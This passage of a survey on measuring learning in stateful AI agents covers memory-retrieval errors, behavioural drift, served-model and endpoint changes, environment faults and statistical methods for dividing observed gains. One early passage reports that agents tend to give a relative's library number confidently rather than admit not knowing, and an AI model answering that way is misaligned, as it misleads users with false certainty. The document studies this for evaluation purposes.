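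The newer model almost eliminates the decline in the first and third rows but not in the others. With search, the original sentence is still in storage, but by session 50 the user has also mentioned the library numbers of an uncle and a cousin, and the search may return those instead. Even a better model can't correct this if it never receives the right sentence, and the agent then tends to give a relative's number confidently rather than admit that it doesn't know.

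Zhu and colleagues trace such errors by replacing parts of the memory system with perfect ones. They test the agent first with its own memory, then with a perfect search that returns everything relevant it has stored, and finally with the relevant passages of the original conversation. Suppose it answers 60%, 85% and 98% of the questions correctly under these conditions. Of the 40 points it loses in normal use, 25 come from search errors, 13 from failures to record information properly, and 2 from mistakes in using the information it was given. The researchers treat this as a guide to which part needs repair rather than an exact division of causes, since the parts can affect one another.

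The accumulated history is what changes along these curves. Later sessions add both text and competing facts, so the main results don't separate the effect of length from that of content. The dates in the conversations are simulated, so the decline would presumably be the same if all 50 sessions ran in one afternoon.

At session 30, the researchers also replaced the model that maintains the memory but kept the same model for answering questions. When GPT-4o-mini replaced GPT-6-luna in maintaining notes, the share of stored facts lost by session 50 was 18 percentage points higher than in a matching run without the change. Memories that keep the original conversations lost no additional facts.

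The questions may make the agents look more reliable than they would be in practice, because each one names the fact it asks for. A real user might just ask for an email to "my gym" and expect the agent to remember which gym. When the researchers phrased the questions in this less direct way, accuracy fell across the memory systems. But an agent can forget an old library number and still get better at new tasks, so a falling curve of this kind doesn't rule out real learning.

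### Changes of manner in long coding sessions

A long session can also change how an agent answers questions unrelated to its work. In *CONTEXTECHO*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied real coding sessions at several points, asked each copy questions such as what its favourite programming language was, and then deleted the copy. A model that says it has no preferences in a fresh chat might pick Python after a long session. Another model scored each answer from 0 to 3 on how closely it kept to an assistant's usual manner.

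The main comparison was with meaningless filler of the same length and turn structure, rather than with an empty chat, so the gap reflects content, not length. In one session of 9,643 agent steps, this gap averaged at least 0.30 points in either direction for 17 of 23 models. All 23 received the same transcript, produced by a Claude model, so some may have shifted toward Claude's style instead of drifting from their own.

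The researchers then used 57 sessions, mainly with Claude Sonnet 5. The average gap was 0.165 points according to the main judge, but other judges disagreed even about its direction, and the gap was indistinguishable from zero when two judges' verdicts were combined. The pattern over the session is more informative. The gap was already there a tenth of the way through and shrank slightly afterwards. Someone who compared only a fresh chat with the end of the session could easily have concluded that the change built up gradually.

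Shuffled sessions and sessions from unrelated projects had about the same effect as the agent's own history. This counts as drift here because the agent's manner could change without it learning anything about its project. Drift can still affect a test of skill. When Ding and colleagues asked for a single command with no introduction, four Anthropic models broke the rule more often after the real session than after filler. A scoring program that accepts only a bare command would mark those answers wrong, and the later snapshots could appear to have lost a skill they still had.

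Real history seemed to help with tool use. At 25 points in coding work, three models filled in the details of their next tool call more accurately after the Claude session than after an equally long session on an unrelated task. The advantage nearly disappeared when the next step belonged to a different task, so it probably came from file paths and error messages still in the context. It also depended on scoring, and was statistically significant for only one of the three models when the researchers counted missing or unreadable calls as failures.

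## Changes in the served model and the test environment over time

An evaluator can test an agent's saved states in one afternoon, but the run that produced them may have taken days or weeks, and the provider may have changed the model during that time. Several groups have looked for such changes by repeatedly sending hosted models the same questions over weeks or months.

The longest of these records covers 18 months. Venugopal, Mahjoubi and Olivetti (2026), in *Probing Materials Knowledge in LLMs*, repeatedly asked OpenAI's models to predict the bandgaps of the same compounds, using the same prompts each time. (A material's bandgap, measured in electronvolts, largely determines how well it conducts electricity.)

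| Model | Average error (eV) | Largest deviation from that average |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 1.3 | 9% |
| Fine-tuned GPT model | 0.84 | 13% |
| GPT-3.5 | 2.4 | 19% |
| GPT-4o | 1.9 | 43% |

GPT-4o's error jumped within a day. Venugopal and colleagues attribute the jump to a change on 20 November 2024 in the endpoint, the service that answers requests for a given model name. The smaller figures are harder to interpret because the largest deviation tends to grow with the number of dates tested, and some of it is due to chance.

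Providers also offer dated versions of their models, which are supposed to stay the same. OpenAI attaches a code called a system fingerprint to its answers to identify the configuration that produced them. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, collected 69,600 of these codes over two months for six model names. They concluded that none of the names, including the dated ones, referred to a stable enough configuration. An evaluator who saves the code with every answer will know which dates to check for changes. A new code doesn't prove that the answers have changed, since the provider may only have updated its server software.

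Ristea and Mavroudis also describe an update in April 2025 that made GPT-4o unusually agreeable. OpenAI reversed it within four days, and the model kept the same name throughout. A week-long run could have used the model before, during and after the update.

### Detecting a change from a single token

Rerunning a benchmark every hour would reveal many changes but is expensive. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) presents a much cheaper method. Before a model writes a token, it calculates a probability for every token it could write. About 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, return the logarithms of the highest few of these probabilities. The method sends the letter "x", asks for one token in reply and records these log probabilities.

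The numbers fluctuate even when nobody has changed the model. Servers process requests in batches, and the other requests in a batch slightly affect the arithmetic. The method therefore compares two groups of replies:

1. Send the same prompt $N$ times in each of two periods.
2. For each token $i$, average its log probability in each period, giving $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$.
3. Average the absolute differences over all $n$ tokens:

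$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)}-\bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

4. Pool all the replies, deal them at random into two new groups and recalculate $S$. Repeat this many times.

The p-value is the share of random deals that give an $S$ at least as large as the real one. Suppose there are only two tokens, with averages of −0.5 and −1.2 in the first period and −0.7 and −1.1 in the second. The differences are 0.2 and 0.1, so $S$ is 0.15. If only 3 of 1,000 random deals reach 0.15, the p-value is 0.003 and the model has probably changed.

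Chauvin and colleagues tested the method on small open models they had deliberately altered, and it could detect a single step of fine-tuning. Checking an endpoint every hour for a year would cost about $0.14 with this method at GPT-4.1's prices, compared with $332 using a set of 100 algebra questions.

They then monitored 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months. They compared each set of 24 replies with the next 24, and reported a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average. With that many tests, an ordinary significance threshold would have produced constant false alarms. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints. An $S$ of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities have typically changed by a factor of about 2.7, so this rule misses the subtle changes that the method caught in the laboratory.

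Most of the 37 suspected changes are unconfirmed. When the researchers asked providers about earlier suspected changes, two declined to give details and two others didn't reply. At least one of the 37 was probably superficial, because the probabilities stayed the same and only the text of the tokens changed.

The overall rate was 0.86 suspected changes per endpoint per year. At that rate, a one-day run has about a 0.2% chance of including one, and a two-month study has about a 13% chance. Comparing runs from different months is therefore much riskier than reading a curve from a single day. The rate also varied by provider, with 2.2 a year at Fireworks and no detected changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. Of the 37 suspected changes, 34 affected models with public weights, although users might expect those models to be the most stable.

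*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method for detecting model changes that needs only the output text, so it works on endpoints that don't return probabilities. The method searches for prompts on which two first tokens are almost equally likely. At the least random setting, a model normally gives the same first token every time, but on these prompts tiny fluctuations make it switch between the two. Even a slight change to the weights can make one token clearly more likely, so that only that token appears.

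The researchers checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. One matched an entry in Together AI's changelog. On 29 January 2026, the provider began sending requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. An evaluator who hadn't read the changelog could have kept testing without noticing the switch.

Neither method shows whether a change makes an agent better or worse. Both test only the start of a reply, so they can miss a change that affects only long answers.

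### Time of day and day of the week

A model's performance might also rise and fall regularly without any lasting change. In *Daily and Weekly Periodicity in Large Language Model Performance*, Tschisgale and Wulff (2026) gave one dated version of GPT-4o the same physics question ten times every three hours, from 5 August to 31 October 2025. The question was about how long two batteries can power two bulbs in different circuits. It had four options, and the model got a quarter point for each one it correctly selected or left out. The average score over 6,930 answers was 0.632, with no significant upward or downward trend.

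Tschisgale and Wulff then used Fourier analysis, which breaks a series into regular waves. Six waves stood out, with periods from 8.6 hours to 7.3 days. Together they accounted for 20.3% of the variance in the ten-answer averages, and the combined wave had a range of 0.139 points on the 0-to-1 scale. Tschisgale and Wulff suggest that busy servers may use shortcuts that lower answer quality.

None of the six waves had a period of 24 hours. The researchers explain that if a daily rhythm is stronger on some days of the week than on others, the analysis should show waves at one cycle per day plus or minus one cycle per week, which correspond to periods of 21.0 and 28.0 hours. They found periods of 21.0 and 30.9 hours.

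The study's figures give good reason to doubt these cycles. Single answers had a standard deviation of 0.260, so averages of ten independent answers would have a variance of $0.260^2/10$, or about 0.0068, by chance alone. The strengths of the six waves add up to 0.00139. If that is 20.3% of the total variance, the total is about 0.0069, and chance could account for nearly all of it.

Chance could also produce the six waves. The analysis tested about 87 frequencies, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, so noise alone would produce about four statistically significant waves on average. The 20.3% includes the full strength of every wave that passed the significance test. Small daily cycles may exist, but this study is weak evidence for them. Chauvin and colleagues found no change in the same version of GPT-4o between June and December 2025, although their method compares whole days and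 could easily miss a daily cycle.

A shorter test used agents instead of a single question. In *Agents of Discovery*, Diefenbacher, Hallin and colleagues (2026) had a team of GPT-4.1 agents write code to search simulated collider data for a hidden particle. Average scores stayed fairly stable when they repeated the experiment on five days, including a weekend. Five runs failed on the Monday and four on the Wednesday, which the researchers consider normal variation. With 16 runs per set-up and widely scattered scores, the test could have missed a moderate effect. The averages also leave out failed runs, so additional failures on a given day would not lower that day's average.

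The model responded faster at the weekend, presumably because fewer people were using it. In any evaluation with a time limit, an agent that starts on Thursday and finishes on Sunday may therefore complete more steps per hour towards the end, and its scores may rise even if the quality of each step stays the same.

### Three bugs in Claude

Outside tests can show that answers changed, but the provider is usually better placed to find out why. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (September 2025) explains how three bugs made Claude models worse for several weeks.

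| Bug | Start | Models affected | Main fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer contexts | 5 August | Sonnet 4 | 4 September |
| Servers produced stray Thai or Chinese characters and obvious errors in code | 25 August | Opus 4 and 4.1, Sonnet 4 | 2 September |
| A compiler fault sometimes removed the most probable token | 25–26 August | Haiku 3.5, possibly Sonnet 4 and Opus 3 | 4–12 September |

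The first bug initially affected 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4. On 29 August, a routine change in how the company spread requests among its servers increased that share, which peaked at 16% for an hour on 31 August. The bug affected a far smaller share of requests on Amazon's and Google's cloud services, with a peak of 0.18% on Amazon's.

The danger for a long run is greater than these percentages suggest, because once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. If 16% of calls had been misrouted independently, almost every run of 100 calls would have included around 16 misrouted ones. Because follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, some runs could have had nearly all their calls misrouted and others none. Two copies of an agent started at the same moment could then get quite different scores.

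Anthropic's own evaluations didn't detect the decline users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A benchmark score can therefore stay steady while the service is faulty.

Anthropic also states that it never lowers model quality because of demand, time of day or server load. This doesn't contradict Tschisgale and Wulff, who tested another company's model. They measured one model's answers to one question but couldn't see what the servers were doing, so the link to server load is their hypothesis. Anthropic can inspect its own servers and knows its own decisions, but outsiders can't check its statement.

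Model quality could depend on server load even if no provider lowers it on purpose. The compiler fault appeared only with certain batch sizes, and batch sizes vary with how busy a server is, so a fault like that could appear more often at certain times of day.

### The same model from different providers

When a model's weights are public, many companies can serve it, and switching between them may change the model's behaviour without changing its name. *Ventor-QTest* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) compared seven endpoints offering the same version of DeepSeek V4 Flash, including DeepSeek's own service, which was the reference.

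The first test measured typical differences between each endpoint and the reference model. The researchers gave each endpoint 12 prompts that asked for a random choice among a few digits, repeated each prompt 50 times, and compared the mix of answers with the reference probabilities. All six outside endpoints differed significantly from the reference. The second test looked for rare but large differences. Each endpoint generated 20 passages of 500 tokens, and the researchers used the reference model to measure how improbable each passage was overall. DigitalOcean's endpoint had the most extreme passages.

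These differences made little difference to scores on GPQA-Diamond, a set of difficult science questions, where all seven endpoints scored between 69.7% and 74.7%. Results varied more on Terminal-Bench, whose 89 tasks require many steps at a command line. DeepSeek's own service solved 53.9% of them, compared with 37.1% for DigitalOcean's endpoint. The table groups the tasks by how many model calls they usually took on five of the other endpoints.

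| Tasks | DigitalOcean | Average of the five | DigitalOcean timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest quarter | 82.6% | 76.5% | 4 of 23 |
| Second quarter | 31.8% | 62.7% | 10 of 22 |
| Third quarter | 18.2% | 37.3% | 16 of 22 |
| Longest quarter | 13.6% | 28.2% | 17 of 22 |

Wu and colleagues suggest that rare, large deviations hurt performance more in long tasks because there are more chances for one to occur. But the other endpoints also did worse on longer tasks, and DigitalOcean's disadvantage was largest in the second quarter. Another endpoint, StreamLake, had passages nearly as extreme as DigitalOcean's and still solved 58.4% of the tasks, more than DeepSeek's own service.

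Slow responses are a simpler explanation, since 47 of DigitalOcean's 56 failures were timeouts. The researchers ran the fidelity tests and the benchmark at different times, and they acknowledge that they can't show what caused the failures. A short question-and-answer test may miss a problem that ruins a long run. If an endpoint slows down halfway through a run, someone measuring learning may conclude that the agent has forgotten something.

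### Rate limits, rebuilt containers and altered accounts

The environment can change even when the model does not. Ye and colleagues had to drop some of their tasks because websites were updated, but an update that only makes a task easier or harder can go unnoticed.

Rate limits, which cap the number of requests a user can send, can also affect scores. Chauvin and colleagues sometimes hit OpenRouter's limits when other users' traffic was heavy, and their program waited and tried again. Waiting does little harm to a daily endpoint check, but it reduces the working time of an agent with a deadline.

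How evaluators treat provider errors can matter even more. In the Terminal-Bench comparison, Wu and colleagues reran 57 attempts on the Ark endpoint after provider errors, and Ark ended with 53 successes out of 89. If those 57 attempts were all on different tasks and had counted as failures, Ark could have had at most 32 successes. Evaluators should therefore set the rules for reruns in advance and record when each error happened. If errors cluster early in a run, counting them as failures will make the agent appear to learn.

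*When Agent Evaluation Becomes Unreliable* (Chen, 2026) gives a detailed example of changes between batches of runs. It uses τ-bench, a customer service benchmark in which one language model plays the customer and the agent uses tools to look up and change database records. Chen translated the agent's instructions, tool descriptions and error messages into Chinese, one at a time, and counted how often the agent stalled, meaning it sent at least five nearly empty replies in a row.

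The agent stalled in 9.81% of attempts with everything in English, 1.76% with all three parts in Chinese and 0.65% with only the tool descriptions in Chinese. The platform occasionally rebuilt its execution environment, and one rebuild interrupted the batch that tested the three parts separately. The interruption lasted less than an hour. A separate check over periods about ten times as long found no sign of a version change, but Chen doesn't rule one out.

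The comparison has a bigger weakness. The attempts with everything in English and those with everything in Chinese came from earlier batches, at least a day before the others. Chen compared attempts in pairs with the same task, simulated customer, customer language and repetition number. For pair $i$, the difference is

$$Y_i^{\text{new}}-Y_i^{\text{old}} = E_i + (D^{\text{new}}-D^{\text{old}})$$

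plus noise, where $E_i$ is the effect of the translation and $D$ is the effect of conditions common to a whole batch. The task's difficulty cancels, but the change in $D$ is the same in every pair, so it remains however many pairs there are. A drop of nine points would take a lot of drift to explain. The gap of 1.11 points between translating everything and translating only the tool descriptions could easily be drift or chance. Chen notes that repeating all the versions in one period, in the reverse order, would reduce the problem, but did not run that test.

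In the same benchmark, the scoring program altered the test data. To work out the correct final records, it reset the database and ran the reference solution on it, but it never restored the agent's version. This did not affect the first score, because the program had already recorded the agent's result. But Chen's software scored each attempt again after the session ended, when the database held the reference solution's records, so an agent that said goodbye without doing anything could pass the database check.

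Chen corrected the scores by replaying the agents' recorded actions on a clean database. Across 4,320 attempts, the success rate fell from 94.3% to 65.5%. Each agent lost between 24 and 34 percentage points, and the agent in first place dropped to third. A fault like this could also create a false learning curve if an evaluator changed the scoring software halfway through a run and the scores jumped as a result.

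Earlier tasks can also change a test account in ways that make a correct answer look wrong. Giving each task a new account prevents this, as long as the agent's notes don't refer to earlier accounts.

### Controls that can run alongside the agent

The most direct protection against changes in the served model is to download a model and keep its weights unchanged, as Venugopal and colleagues recommend for work that needs long-term stability. Provider updates then can't explain a change in results. The evaluator also needs to keep the same server software, settings and hardware, because these can change the outputs too. Fixed weights don't prevent changes in websites or databases, and the option doesn't exist for models that companies offer only as a service.

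**Sentinel tasks** are a few tasks that a fresh agent repeats throughout the evaluation, always from the same starting files. Since this agent keeps no memory between runs, a lasting change in its success rate suggests that the model or the environment has changed. The learning agent must never see the sentinel tasks or their results. Tasks that the fresh agent solves about half the time work best, because its success rate on them can rise or fall.

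A small set of sentinel tasks can detect only large changes. If a fresh agent attempts each of ten tasks four times a day and succeeds half the time, the daily success rate has a standard error of about 8 percentage points. With five days of results before a suspected change and five days after it, the standard error of the difference is 5 points, which is small enough to confirm a 15-point jump but not a 3-point one.

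Two checks that need fewer resources help locate the cause by testing the model and the environment separately. Tracking token probabilities can detect a change in the model, and replaying a fixed list of tool calls can detect a change in the environment. When Chen replayed the agents' actions, all 33,402 tool responses matched the originals character for character.

In interleaved stateless runs, the evaluator gives each task to a stateful agent and a stateless one at nearly the same time, choosing at random which goes first. Suppose the stateful agent solves 60% of the later tasks. A stateless agent tested alongside it solves 50% of them, but one tested a week earlier, before a model update, solved only 40%. The stateful agent's gain is 10 points, whereas a comparison with the earlier run would put it at 20. Each agent needs its own account and container, and together they must stay below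 the rate limit. Several pairs are better than one, because a single agent may get stuck on a faulty server.

The table shows what an evaluator could expect to see in four simple cases.

| What happens | Replayed tool calls | Token probabilities | Sentinel tasks | Gain over the stateless agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The agent learns | Same | Same | Same | Grows |
| The provider replaces the model | Same | Change | Often change | Changes if the new model uses notes better or worse |
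| A website or database changes | Often change | Same | May change | May shrink if the notes are out of date |
| The endpoint slows down | Same | Same | More timeouts | Changes if one agent needs more time than the other |

Staggering the start dates of identical copies helps show whether a jump in scores comes from a change on a particular date or from a copy's progress through the tasks. Suppose three copies each do ten tasks a day for four days, starting on Monday, Wednesday and Friday, and the provider updates the model early on Saturday. The Monday copy has already finished by then. The Wednesday copy's scores jump after task 30, and the Friday copy's after task 10. If learning or an easier group of tasks had caused the jump, it would appear at about the same task in all three copies.

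Staggering start dates is less useful against slow drift because drift produces no clear jump to line up. Starting copies on every day of the week spreads any weekly pattern over all positions in the schedule. If an evaluator can run only a few copies, giving each one an interleaved stateless partner is usually better than adding more start dates, because comparing each copy with its partner measures the gain even when nobody knows what changed.

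## Statistical methods for dividing up an observed improvement

An evaluator can start to divide an improvement among its causes after running stateful and stateless agents side by side, in more than one task order. In a hypothetical benchmark of 200 tasks, each agent works through 20 tasks a day for ten days. The agent makes 16 parallel attempts at each task, and its score is the share that succeed. Five stateful agents follow the benchmark's fixed order, and each has a stateless partner that does the same task at nearly the same time. Over the same ten days, other stateless agents do the tasks in random orders, and the evaluator interleaves their attempts with the rest.

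| Runs | First 100 tasks | Last 100 tasks | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stateful, fixed order | 40% | 58% | 18 points |
| Stateless, fixed order | 40% | 50% | 10 points |
| Stateless, random orders | 44% | 46% | 2 points |

### Dividing 18 points among order, time and experience

The stateless partners improved by 10 points without remembering anything, so the evaluator attributes the other 8 points of the stateful agents' improvement to experience. When the tasks are in random order, the two halves are equally hard on average, so the stateless partners' 2-point rise in those runs must come from time, perhaps because the served model got slightly better. The remaining 8 of the stateless partners' 10 points are attributed to the order of the tasks.

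Economists call the first of these subtractions a difference-in-differences. They use it, for example, to compare the change in employment in a state that raised its minimum wage with the change in a neighbouring state that didn't. Here it is

$$(58-40)-(50-40)=8$$

The full division into 8, 2 and 8 points rests on four assumptions:

1. Without experience, the stateful agents would have improved by the same 10 points as their partners. This is reasonable if both use the same model, software and servers.
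2. Random orders make the two halves equally hard. With only a few orders this may be untrue by chance, and it also requires the evaluator to restore the environment before every task.
3. Time has the same effect in fixed and random orders. Running everything over the same ten days makes this plausible.
4. The effects add up, so each cause contributes the same number of points whatever the other causes are doing.

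The difference-in-differences measures how much the benefit of experience grew between the halves, which can be much less than the benefit itself. Suppose the stateful agents had learned most of what they needed from the first ten tasks and scored 46% in the first half and 58% in the second. They would have led their partners by 6 points and then 8, so the difference-in-differences would be only 2 points.

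The fourth assumption is the least safe, and the evaluator can check it by running stateful agents in random orders too. If the effects are additive, those agents should improve by 10 points, 2 from time and 8 from experience. If they improve by only 4, experience adds 2 points in random orders but 8 in the fixed one, probably because agents learn the lessons at a better time in the fixed order.

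The division of the 18 points now depends on which factor the evaluator changes first. Changing the order first lowers the stateful agents' rise to 4 points, which attributes 14 points to order and 2 to experience. Removing experience first lowers it to 10, which attributes 8 points to each factor. Six points appear only when the agent has both its memory and the fixed order. The evaluator should report the two learning effects separately, 8 points in the fixed order and 2 in random ones. Shuffling may even turn a gain into a loss, as it seemed to in the web-browsing study by Ye and colleagues.

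### Why five runs count as five observations

The 8 points are an average over five pairs of runs. In the separate pairs, the stateful agent's rise exceeded its partner's by 2, 14, 5, 12 and 7 points. These differences have a standard deviation of 4.95, so the standard error of their mean is

$$\frac{4.95}{\sqrt{5}}\approx 2.2$$

The 95% interval is 8 ± 2.78 × 2.21, or 1.9 to 14.1 points. The multiplier is 2.78 instead of the usual 1.96 because the variation between runs is estimated roughly, from only five numbers. Experience probably helped, but the data fit a small benefit about as well as a very large one.

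Treating each of the ten agents' 32,000 attempts as an independent observation would make the interval too narrow, because the tasks in a stateful run share a history. The usual formula for percentages would give a standard error of 1.1 points and an interval of 5.8 to 10.2, which is about a third as wide. If an agent writes down a false rule at task 12, the rule may affect all 16 attempts at each of the remaining 188 tasks. Those failures are evidence of one mistake, which an agent in a new run might not make.

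Casheekar and Tangirala's general rule is to treat the whole connected stream as the unit of analysis when persistence is part of the evaluation. In their experiment with delayed writes, grouping the connected runs reduced 400 rows of data to 200 units. Grouping stops the analyst from double-counting one run's influence on another, but it doesn't remove that influence.

The shared history also makes it harder to rerun interrupted tasks. *Are Online Skill and Memory Modules Always Worth Their Tokens?* (2026) notes that if a browser crashes during a stateless task, the evaluator can rerun that task alone and substitute the result. With a memory system, every later task has already used a memory that lacks whatever the agent would have learned from the interrupted task. The researchers therefore reran such tasks immediately, before the agent moved on.

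Statisticians have a standard correction for observations that come in groups. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies it to language-model tests in which several questions share a passage of text:

$$SE_{\text{clustered}}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_{c}D_c^2}$$

Here $n$ is the number of questions, and $D_c$ is the sum of each score in group $c$ minus the overall average. If scores within a group tend to be high or low together, these differences add up instead of cancelling, and the error grows. On DROP, a reading test with 9,622 questions about 588 passages, the error grew from 0.44 to 1.34 points.

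Even a weak correlation within groups matters when the groups are large. If every run has $m$ tasks with a correlation of $\rho$ between them, the ordinary standard error of a run's average score is too small by a factor of $\sqrt{1+(m-1)\rho}$. For 200 tasks and a correlation of only 0.01, the factor is 1.7. Miller's formula works well only with many groups, so with five pairs of runs it is safer to calculate one number per pair, as above.

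More tasks can't make up for too few runs. *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (Messing, 2026) reports a similar problem in evaluations that use language models as judges. In simulations, ordinary 95% intervals contained the true value less and less often as the number of test items grew, because the extra items narrowed the intervals but did not reduce the error from the choice of judge and prompt.

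*Agent Evaluation Reliability* (Hardy, Azam and colleagues, 2026) reports a related limit for rankings of models. Most benchmarks in the study had tested models with only two or three kinds of agent software, and which model came first often depended on the software. Even an infinite number of similar tasks would have raised the reliability of the rankings by no more than about 0.10 on a scale from 0 to 1. The invented example is limited instead by its small number of runs.

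*AGIBenchmark* (2026) reports 1,080 episodes but states that they aren't 1,080 independent problems, because all of them reuse the same 24 tasks. No task runs twice under identical conditions, so the study can't estimate how much results would vary on a rerun. Every configuration follows the same order, always ending with 12 episodes in a second version of the environment, so a difference between the two versions could also come from time.

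### Which tasks and orders the interval covers

The interval of 1.9 to 14.1 applies to new runs of the same agent on the same 200 tasks in the fixed order. A claim about similar tasks the agent hasn't seen needs a wider interval. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), a guide from the US standards institute NIST, distinguishes these two targets. NIST's announcement of the guide, *New Report*, calls them benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy.

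Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, show what repeated attempts can contribute to the second target. For $M$ tasks with $N$ independent attempts at each, the variance of the average score is

$$\frac{1}{M}\left(\tau^2+\frac{E[\rho_i(1-\rho_i)]}{N}\right)$$

where $\rho_i$ is the agent's true success rate on task $i$ and $\tau$ is the standard deviation of those rates. Suppose a stateless agent averages 45% on 200 tasks and $\tau$ is 30 percentage points. With one attempt per task, the standard error is 3.5 points. Sixteen attempts reduce it to 2.2, but no number of attempts can reduce it below 2.1. After that, only new tasks help.

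Comparing two agents on the same tasks removes much of this uncertainty, because a hard task lowers both scores. Miller calls this gain in precision free, since it takes no extra data. The evaluator only has to subtract one agent's score from the other's on each task or run before calculating the error.

### A model with a term for each cause

Subtracting averages works when the design is tidy. If some runs stopped early or the pace varied, a regression model can use the uneven data. A mixed-effects logistic model suits tasks that an agent either passes or fails:

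$$\log\frac{p_{ir}}{1-p_{ir}}=\alpha_i+\beta_1k_{ir}+\beta_2t_{ir}+\beta_3s_r+\beta_4s_rk_{ir}+u_r$$

Here $p_{ir}$ is the chance of success on task $i$ in run $r$. The position $k$ goes from 0 for the first task to 1 for the last, $t$ is elapsed time in days, and $s$ is 1 for a stateful run and 0 for a stateless one. The left-hand side is the logarithm of the odds of success. A mixed-effects model estimates some terms directly, such as the $\beta$s, and treats others, such as $u_r$, as random draws whose typical size it estimates.

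| Term | Meaning | What to expect |
|---|---|---|
| $\alpha_i$ | How easy task $i$ is for a stateless agent at the start | Varies widely |
| $\beta_1$ | Effect of a later position on a stateless agent | Zero, unless earlier tasks leave changes in the environment |
| $\beta_2$ | Effect of each day that passes | Zero without drift |
| $\beta_3$ | Advantage of the stateful agent on the first task | Zero, since it has no experience yet |
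| $\beta_4$ | Growth of that advantage from the first task to the last | Positive if experience helps |
| $u_r$ | Luck that raises or lowers a whole run | Varies around zero |

The terms that are expected to be zero are useful checks. In the example, the stateful agents have no advantage in the first half, and in the second their odds of success are 1.38 times their partners'. If the tasks within each half were equally hard, $\beta_4$ would be about 0.65 and $\beta_3$ about −0.16. Taken literally, the negative $\beta_3$ means that the memory system hurts the agent while it is still empty. The system's extra instructions might do that, but more likely the benefit grew late in the run and a straight line fits it badly. Separate estimates for each quarter of the run would show which explanation is right.

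Like any gain, $\beta_4$ is a net figure, so it includes the effect of the growing text in the agent's context.

Whether the model can separate these terms depends on the design of the evaluation:

| Design | What the data cannot separate |
|---|---|
| One stateful run | Any of the terms |
| Several stateful runs in one order, at a steady pace | Task, position, elapsed time and experience |
| Several stateful and stateless pairs in one order, at a steady pace | $\alpha_i$, $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ |
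| One stateful and one stateless run, in random orders | $\beta_3$ and $\beta_4$ from luck in those two runs; $\beta_1$ from $\beta_2$ at a steady pace |
| Many pairs in random orders, at a steady pace | $\beta_1$ and $\beta_2$ |
| Many pairs in random orders, with pauses of random length | Nothing, if the model is right |

If the runs start on different dates, the model needs another term for the calendar date. In the example, all the runs share the same ten days, so date and elapsed time are the same thing.

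Statistical software often prints an estimate even when the design can't support one. If all the runs follow one order and the analyst treats task difficulty as random, the software will still estimate $\beta_1$, because the model assumes that difficulty is unrelated to position. In a benchmark that goes from easy tasks to hard ones, that assumption is false and the estimate is invalid. Hardy and colleagues warn similarly that in Bayesian models, the analyst's prior assumptions can produce an estimate for a comparison that the data don't support.

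The model above also needs a second random effect, because the five pairs differed in how much the stateful agent improved. The existing effect, $u_r$, doesn't capture this variation in slope. It moves a whole run up or down, so it cancels when the analyst compares two halves of the same run. Adding a term $w_rk_{ir}$, with a random $w_r$ for each run, lets the slope vary. Without this term, the software would treat 16,000 stateful attempts as nearly independent evidence about $\beta_4$ and would again overstate the precision of the estimate. The model also needs a random effect for each combination of task and run, because the 16 attempts at one task share the same notes.

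The choice of scale can decide whether learning appears to help. Suppose a stateless agent goes from 50% to 80% and a stateful one from 70% to 91%. The stateful agent's advantage shrinks by 9 percentage points, but its odds of success rise by a factor of 4.33, compared with 4 for the stateless agent, so $\beta_4$ is positive. Both results are correct. In the main example, the scale hardly matters because every score is close to 50%. Dividing the rise in log odds gives 45% to order, 11% to time and 44% to experience, almost the same shares as the split of 8, 2 and 8 percentage points.

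*HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025), from the UK AI Security Institute, recommends models of this family for AI evaluations and comes with software that fits them. In a multilevel model, the estimate for each group of data also draws on similar groups. Luettgau and colleagues argue that this keeps results stable even with fewer than 20 data points, which helps when tasks are expensive to run. With only five runs, however, the estimated variation between runs will still depend heavily on the analyst's prior assumptions. NIST notes that mixed models require more assumptions than simple averages but also provide ways of checking some of them.

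For five tidy pairs, the simple interval is the better headline result. The model is more useful for finding out why the pairs differ.

### A permutation test for order effects

A permutation test can check whether learning depends on order without assuming any particular distribution of scores. Suppose the evaluator also runs five stateful–stateless pairs in random orders, and the differences between their rises are −3, 6, 1, 4 and 2 points. Their mean is 2, compared with 8 in the fixed order. The test then has three steps:

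1. Put all ten differences in one pool.
2. Divide the pool into two groups of five in every possible way. There are 252.
3. Count the divisions in which the group means differ by at least 6 points.

If order made no difference, a gap this large would appear in 18 of the 252 possible assignments, or about one time in 14, so the p-value is 0.07. This is suggestive but not strong evidence that learning depends on order, even though the two estimates, 8 points and 2, look very different.

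The test is valid only if the labels "fixed" and "random" could have been swapped. If the evaluator did all the fixed-order runs in March and all the random-order runs in April, a model update could produce the same gap. Assigning each run's start time at random prevents this.

Such a test can't give a significant result when a study has too few runs. Six runs can be split into two groups of three in only 20 ways, so the smallest possible two-sided p-value is 0.10. Ye and colleagues ran each order three times, so comparing their default order with one shuffle could never give a significant result, however large the gap. Combining their two shuffles gives more runs, but a claim about random orders in general would still rest on only two orders.

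### Resampling whole runs

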